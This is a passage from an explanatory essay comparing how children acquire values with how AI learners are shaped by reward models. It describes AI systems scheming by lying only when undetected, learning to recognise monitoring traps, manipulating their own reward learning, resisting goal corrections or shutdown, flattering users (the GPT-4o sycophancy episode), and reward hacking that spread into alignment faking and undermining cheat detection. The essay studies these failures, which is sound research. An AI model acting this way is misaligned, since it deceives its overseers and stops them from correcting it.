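These experiments show what helps a human infant, who has innate drives that make caregivers' reactions matter. In their introduction to a journal issue on why social interaction helps, Luchkina, Elmlinger and Goldstein say that the mechanisms remain unclear, in humans and in other species. If timing helps mainly because it holds a baby's attention, an artificial learner that processes all its input may gain nothing from it beyond accurate reinforcement. If timing helps because the baby recognises a partner who is trying to communicate, a machine would need some equivalent of that recognition.

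Simulations suggest that some social learning doesn't require a model of what the other agent wants or believes. In one such simulation, an agent searching for rewards gave extra weight to actions it had seen an expert take, and its picture of the environment came to resemble the expert's. *Social contingency in embodied neural networks relies on co-constructed dynamical mechanisms* (2026) examined networks trained to detect whether another agent was responding to them. The networks relied on a mechanism that the two agents created together as they interacted. A stand-in that scores actions one at a time, after they are finished, doesn't interact in this way.

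Researchers could test the analogy directly. They could easily repeat Goldstein's experiment on a machine by training one copy on its own rewards and another on the first copy's reward schedule, though theory already predicts the result. Repeating Warneken and Tomasello's experiment would be harder but more informative. Researchers would need a learner that already helps people for some reason other than reward. They would have a stand-in reward it for helping for a period, then test what it does when the rewards stop.

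## Whether the learner acquires the value or learns to win approval

A learner may tell the truth because it values honesty or because honesty earns approval. Both kinds of learner behave alike while somebody is checking, and a reward model gives them the same score. Their behavior differs only when a lie would go unnoticed, which is also when a caregiver is least able to observe them.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes explains why he expects a learner trained on a stand-in's scores to care about approval rather than honesty. His argument is about reward functions that depend only on the learner's visible actions and the state of the world, which he calls behaviourist after the school of psychology. A reward model trained on human ratings is behaviourist because its input is a clip or an answer, not the thinking that produced it. Byrnes is mainly concerned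 with brain-like AGI, but he thinks the argument would also apply to future language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning.

### Punishment for lying and punishment for getting caught

The argument has six steps:

1. A reward model trained on a limited number of human ratings solves the problem of speed.
2. The reward model takes only behaviour and its visible results as input, so it can penalise a lie only if something in them gives the lie away.
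3. A penalty for lying is therefore, in practice, a penalty for getting caught lying.
4. A learner can't learn a rule from rewards without sometimes breaking it, and some of its lies will succeed. The rewards then support "don't lie" inconsistently and "don't lie if it would show" consistently, so training favours the second lesson.
5. A trained reward model adds errors of its own, which reinforcement learning will find and exploit.
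6. A learner that can plan applies the lesson widely. It cooperates under supervision but would do serious harm if it were confident that nobody would find out. Byrnes calls this scheming.

Suppose a boy has to say each evening whether he has brushed his teeth, and a stand-in scores his answer after checking whether the toothbrush is wet. On evenings when he hasn't brushed, admitting it scores 0.4, a lie that passes the check scores 1 and a lie that fails it scores 0. His average score on those evenings depends on how many lies the check catches:

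| Share of lies the check catches | Always admits it | Always lies | Lies only when the lie will pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Better checking soon makes habitual lying a bad policy. But as long as the check misses some lies, a boy who lies only when he won't be caught still does slightly better than an honest one. He can also create more chances to lie undetected by running the brush under the tap.

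The last column assumes that the boy knows which lies will succeed. If he can't tell, a check that catches 90% of lies is enough to make honesty his best policy. If he suspects that certain evenings are safe, lying on those evenings is better for him than honesty only if more than 40% of those lies succeed.

Developers might set traps, which are tempting opportunities that they secretly monitor, and penalise the learner whenever it takes one. Byrnes recommends traps as a test but doubts that they would change what the learner wants. He expects a capable learner that is penalised to get better at recognising traps, just as someone who buys a bad scone still likes good scones but looks more carefully at the next one.

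Another objection is that "never lie" is a simpler rule than "never lie unless it's safe", and training may favour simple rules. Byrnes answers that if a game-playing program can learn to avoid Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue, a far more capable learner can learn an exception that helps it predict reward.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that developers reward actions over a limited period, so training should encourage only misconduct that leads to reward within that period. Byrnes replied that people plan far beyond anything they have been rewarded for, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a career plan covering the next thirty years.

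His claim is about what the learner would want to do, not whether it would get the chance. A small child who loves climbing may sincerely wish to go into space. His parents can easily keep him off a rocket, but it is hard to stop him from wanting to go. Likewise, a scheming learner might be harmless for as long as it was closely supervised.

Byrnes accepted in 2025 that chatbots trained on human feedback did not show this kind of scheming. He explained that most of their ability comes from pretraining on text, and that developers limit how far later training can change them. A weak learner that exploits an odd reward may just repeat the word "bean", while a powerful one would make intelligent plans to pursue the same reward. He was more worried about language models trained on tasks that a program can check, because those models often lied and cheated. His explanation of the chatbots' behaviour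 makes his argument hard to test, since good behaviour by today's chatbots doesn't count against it and their obvious lies don't confirm it.

### How good the supervision has to be

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with clip comparisons, wrote in 2022 that he was most hopeful about a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". One way to build such a function is to have people inspect the learner's work with the help of AI assistants, which are improved as the learner improves. In the toothbrush example, the stand-in would start checking for toothpaste once the boy had learned to wet the brush.

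Byrnes grants that such assistants could keep a learner from drifting far towards manipulation. But he expects them to miss some misconduct, in which case the learner would still come to dislike getting caught rather than the misconduct itself.

Shah thought this standard too strict. He argued that the assistants only have to be good enough that the learner can't systematically exploit them, not perfect. He also complained that Byrnes assumed the misbehaving AI would have nearly perfect abilities while the AIs supervising it would have many weaknesses.

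The toothbrush example partly supports Shah. If the check catches 99% of lies, lying is worthwhile only if the boy's hunch can pick out evenings when lies succeed forty times as often as usual. He may never develop such a hunch if the gaps in the check are random. Some lies would still succeed by luck and be rewarded, so Byrnes and Shah disagree partly about whether a few lucky lies can teach a learner to like lying when most lies fail. That probably depends on whether the learner treats a success as luck or works out why the lie succeeded. A learner with a good model of its supervisors is more likely to work out why.

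The assistants also need supervision. Byrnes considered a tower of AGIs, each rewarding a slightly more capable one above it. He doubted that an AGI could read and judge the thoughts of an equally capable AGI as fast as they occurred. More fundamentally, the lowest AGI must already be safe, because no AGI below it can make it safe. Anyone who could build that first safe AGI would have solved the original problem another way, and Byrnes would rather use it directly than have it supervise a more powerful one.

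Shah answers that a human can be the base. A person who isn't scheming supervises a first assistant, then the person and that assistant together supervise a stronger one, and so on. Byrnes conceded that this was a valid reply to his original argument and revised his article, though he rejects the plan for other reasons.

A stand-in would start from the caregiver, and each stage would have to preserve the caregiver's standards. If each of ten stages lost 5% of the standards it received, about 60% would remain after the last stage. More might remain if people corrected the stages at check-ins, or less if one assistant learned to deceive the people checking it.

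A reward function that keeps changing also gives the learner something new to influence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* that an agent that learns its reward function while already acting to maximise it may deliberately manipulate what it learns. Children do something similar when they ask whichever parent is more likely to allow a biscuit. They seem to be finding out the rule, but they have chosen whom to ask in order to get a yes. A learner that understood check-ins could likewise steer people towards judgments that are easy to satisfy. Frequent check-ins correct a stand-in's mistakes, but they also give the learner more chances to do this.

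### Habits that outlast the reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner questioned the idea that a learner trained on reward must end up wanting reward. He argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded act, whether or not the learner comes to care about the reward itself.

Suppose a girl breaks a cup and admits it because she doesn't want her brother to get the blame. Her mother's praise strengthens the concern for her brother that was in her mind when she spoke. By the time she understands how her mother decides whom to praise, she may care about her brother for his own sake. She would then have a reason not to become someone who cares only about praise, because that person would treat her brother worse. On this view, a stand-in can help form a value even though its scores measure only behaviour.

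Byrnes agrees with part of this. He expects learners mostly to want the real things that tended to come just before reward, and his argument doesn't require the learner to think about its score. They disagree about which habits the rewards would strengthen. If the girl sometimes falsely blames her brother and her mother believes her, the praise strengthens that habit too. Her concern for him survives if it keeps her from trying the lie, or if the training stops before she discovers that lying works.

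With any stand-in, it matters when training stops. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) compares continuing to shape a learner's desires through reward with stopping early. If training continues, the learner has more opportunities to exploit the difference between the reward and what the designers meant. If it stops, the learner keeps its current desires, which may depend on the accidental order of its experiences. It may also apply those desires badly once its understanding of the world changes. For example, concern for a brother could grow into concern for people in general, or it could remain loyalty to family at everyone else's expense. Byrnes says the choice is more like "pick your poison" than a solution.

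A stand-in that scores every act for as long as the learner runs is an extreme case of continued shaping. Parents usually stop praising a child for admitting wrongdoing once the child does it reliably, partly because the parents have other things to do. An engineer could copy this by gradually withdrawing the scores, but would first need evidence that the right habits had formed. Good scores are not that evidence, because a learner that has only learned to win approval gets them too.

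### Why children respond to upbringing

Parents also see only behaviour, and children lie to them, yet most children do not grow up into ruthless schemers. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which a machine would lack unless someone built them in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, similarly argued that a machine would respond to kind parents by becoming kind only if that response were built into its design. Engineers who knew how to build that response might find it easier to make the machine kind regardless of how it was raised.

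Byrnes thinks the most important of these drives is Approval Reward, the pleasure of having someone think well of you. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he describes it as part of the brain's own reward function and says it also responds when the other person is absent but would approve or disapprove if they knew.

The brain therefore rewards certain thoughts, whether or not anyone else learns of them. A girl who finds a purse and hands it in may feel proud on the way home as she imagines what her grandmother would say. If she keeps it, she may feel uneasy even though nobody saw her. Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day in most people. These private reactions would give honesty some reward when an outside observer can't supply any.

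Byrnes contrasts this with a person who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than take pride in following them as one might hope, and would be willing to deceive people to get that result. The button reward, like a stand-in's score, depends on what the evaluator observes.

| Situation | Score based on observed behaviour | Approval Reward, in Byrnes's account |
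|---|---|---|
| Honest act that someone sees | High | Good feeling from the person's approval |
| Honest act that nobody sees | None, or the same as for a convincing lie | Weaker good feeling from imagined approval |
| Lie that someone detects | Low | Bad feeling from disapproval |
| Lie that nobody detects | High, if the lie is convincing | Bad feeling from imagined disapproval |

The drive also affects how people react to changes in their own goals. A planning machine whose goal is to cure a disease would tend to resist changes to that goal until the disease is cured, because it might otherwise stop trying. People often welcome changes to their goals because, Byrnes explains, they mostly want to have desires that their friends and idols would admire. A child with this drive can hope to become more patient because he admires a patient aunt. A machine without the drive might treat a correction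 at a check-in as an obstacle.

Approval Reward doesn't guarantee a good result, even in people. Byrnes says it also leads people to seek credit, avoid blame, flatter others and hide problems. People respond most to those they admire, so a thirteen-year-old may ignore a forty-year-old parent and copy a seventeen-year-old. A learner with this drive might care deeply about approval but seek it from someone other than its caregiver.

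Nobody knows how to build the drive into a machine either. Byrnes's explanation involves small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, some of which he has only hypothesised, and he says he hasn't worked out all the details. A machine would also lack a human body, childhood and pace of life, any of which might change how the drive worked. Language models, by contrast, learn to imitate people who have the drive and often behave as if they had it too, but Byrnes takes no position on whether that would last as they become more capable.

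Psychologists also disagree about how much of this children inherit. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes rejects the leading theory, that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms, and proposes an account based on cultural evolution. If she is right, engineers might need to build less into a machine before raising it than Byrnes supposes, and the machine would have to learn more from people. But even without an inherited mechanism for norms, a child might still need an inborn interest in people to learn norms from them.

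Engineers could try to imitate the drive more directly by adding a program that reads the learner's internal activity and rewards honest intentions. One commenter on Byrnes's argument objected that the learner might produce the internal pattern that earns the reward without having honest intentions, and so learn to avoid getting caught in its thoughts as well as its actions. Byrnes partly agreed, adding that some rewards that depend on thoughts, such as curiosity, make the problem worse. He had not yet explained in detail why human social drives should be different.

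Reading the learner's thoughts would still remove one weakness of ordinary reward models, because a convincing lie would no longer score the same as the truth by default. But the program that reads them is also a trained model, and a capable learner might find its mistakes. People may be protected partly because they can't inspect or rewrite their own reward circuits, whereas a machine might be able to do both.

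### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings seemed useful because a thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

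The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery specifically, and the company released the update because of the favourable results.

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, often within seconds. A friend judging the same answer might consider what happened when the user acted on it. Even sincere ratings could therefore teach the wrong lesson. Parents' reactions have the same weakness when a child learns that compliments bring quicker smiles than honest answers.

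The episode supports part of Byrnes's argument, since training on approval produced behaviour that won approval at the expense of what the developers wanted. It doesn't show the hidden motive he predicts. The flattery was easy to notice, and many users complained about it publicly. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was planning to deceive anyone or would have behaved differently if it had known nobody was rating it. The mixture of changes also makes it impossible to tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

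The incident has narrower implications for brain-like learners. OpenAI had many testers and a large audience, yet it overlooked a visible fault because its usual measures were favourable. It could then restore the previous version of the model, but a machine that learned continuously might have no recent copy from before the fault began.

### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported on what else a language model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew allowed such cheating. A program scored the work, and cheating meant getting a high score without solving the problem.

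At about the point when the model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it began to behave worse in unrelated tests. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, went along with harmful requests and undermined work intended to detect cheating. Nobody had rewarded it for any of this. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained on longer tasks where it worked more independently.

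The effect was smaller when the researchers prevented the cheating itself, made the later safety training more varied, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. After being told this, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

The model learned something different depending on how its instructions described the cheating, even though the rewarded behaviour stayed much the same. Similarly, a child whose family encourages her to bluff at cards needn't conclude that lying is fine in other situations, though a child who gets away with secret cheating might. This fits Turner's view that the thinking behind an act helps determine what a learner takes from being rewarded for it. It also supports Byrnes's concern that undetected misconduct can generalise widely and that training on visible behaviour may correct only part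 of the damage.

The result may not apply directly to a brain-like learner. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks on which cheating would work, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises by itself. The learner was also a language model that had read a vast amount of human writing before it received any reward. In that writing, cheats often do other bad things, and people treat a permitted trick differently from a betrayal. Those associations may explain both why the bad behaviour spread and why the instruction worked. A brain-like learner that had never read such writing might not generalize from cheating to other bad behaviour in the same way, but it might not understand permission to cheat either.

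The learner needs context for the stand-in's scores. If a caregiver knows that the stand-in rewards some kind of cheating, telling the learner may limit the harm until the next check-in. Caregivers can't warn about a specific fault they haven't discovered, but they can tell the learner in advance that high scores may sometimes be mistakes.

### Means mistaken for ends

A learner can also go wrong when the caregiver approves honestly and overlooks nothing. People approve of useful steps as well as final goals, and a reward model may not separate the two. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables, when she would rather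 have a healthier ice cream.

They then construct a small world with three situations. In the common situation, the reward is 0 and the learner usually has to wait a long time before it can move on. It then reaches the means, a necessary but unpleasant step with a reward of −1. From there it can stay for as long as it likes or go to the end, which has a large reward and sends it back to the common situation.

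Suppose the end is worth 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. One trip around the loop takes 100 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. No other policy does better. Now suppose the reward model is correct except that it gives the means a score of 5, perhaps because people were pleased to see the learner get close.

| Policy | True reward per step | Reward model's score per step |
|---|---|---|
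| Keep going round the loop | 0.99 | (5 + 100) / 100 = 1.05 |
| Stay at the means forever | −1 | 5 |

The learner stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible policy by the true reward. With these numbers, any mistaken score above about 1.01 has this effect, not just a score of 5. That threshold is only roughly 1% of the reward for reaching the end, but the learner can collect the mistaken score at every step and the reward for reaching the end only once in a hundred.

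The mistake can arise from ordinary comparisons. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the reward it contains plus the reward they expect to follow from where it ends, while the reward model is fitted with the usual formula, which counts only the reward within the clip. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, and there are enough comparisons to connect every situation, the model learns each situation's long-term value instead of its reward.

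In the example, if the common situation scores 0, the means scores 97.02 and the end scores 99.01. The means is only two steps from the next round of waiting, but it scores almost as much as the end because it leads to the end. Staying at the means now earns 97.02 per step, while going round the loop earns 1.96 per step. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, and the learner can still get stuck.

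The advantage scores described earlier leave the best policy unchanged if the data are perfect. Scores for the long-term value of situations change it, because they repeatedly reward the learner for being close to success.

Marklund and colleagues see signs of this problem in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learner had to use a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the reward model gave a high score for getting that far. In Private Eye, it moved back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. (The learner sometimes jumped and missed, so the reward model may also have rewarded near misses.)

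They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist an urge for a minute, then gradually for longer. If an AI therapist's reward model gives a high score to each short success, it may keep arranging one-minute successes and never move on to longer ones. Curing the patient would end the treatment and with it the supply of rewards. Likewise, if people want a machine to switch itself off and reward it for steps towards shutting down, it may keep taking those steps and stay on.

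Better lie detection would not prevent these cases, because they don't involve a hidden motive. A caregiver who looked in would see the learner standing on the ladder. The developer could then correct that score, but Marklund and colleagues warn that the learner might settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own correction. They would prefer a method that separates means from ends in people's choices, though they doubt any method could do so perfectly.

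Their proof that slight confusion is enough applies only to the three-situation example. They expect similar trouble elsewhere if a highly rewarding situation is hard to return to and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. They haven't proved this for complex environments, and they acknowledge that real reward models probably won't mix reward and value exactly as their definition requires. The therapist is hypothetical, and the Atari learners were much simpler than a brain-like AGI. A learner that understands people well might recognise that nobody wants it to stay on the ladder, but it would leave only if that understanding affected its motives as well as its predictions.

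A growing child can reach many goals only once but can repeat many of the steps toward them. A baby whose parents clap when she stands also has her own reasons to go further, such as a toy across the room. A fixed reward model would keep giving the same score for standing, so a learner with no other source of reward would have little reason to take a step.
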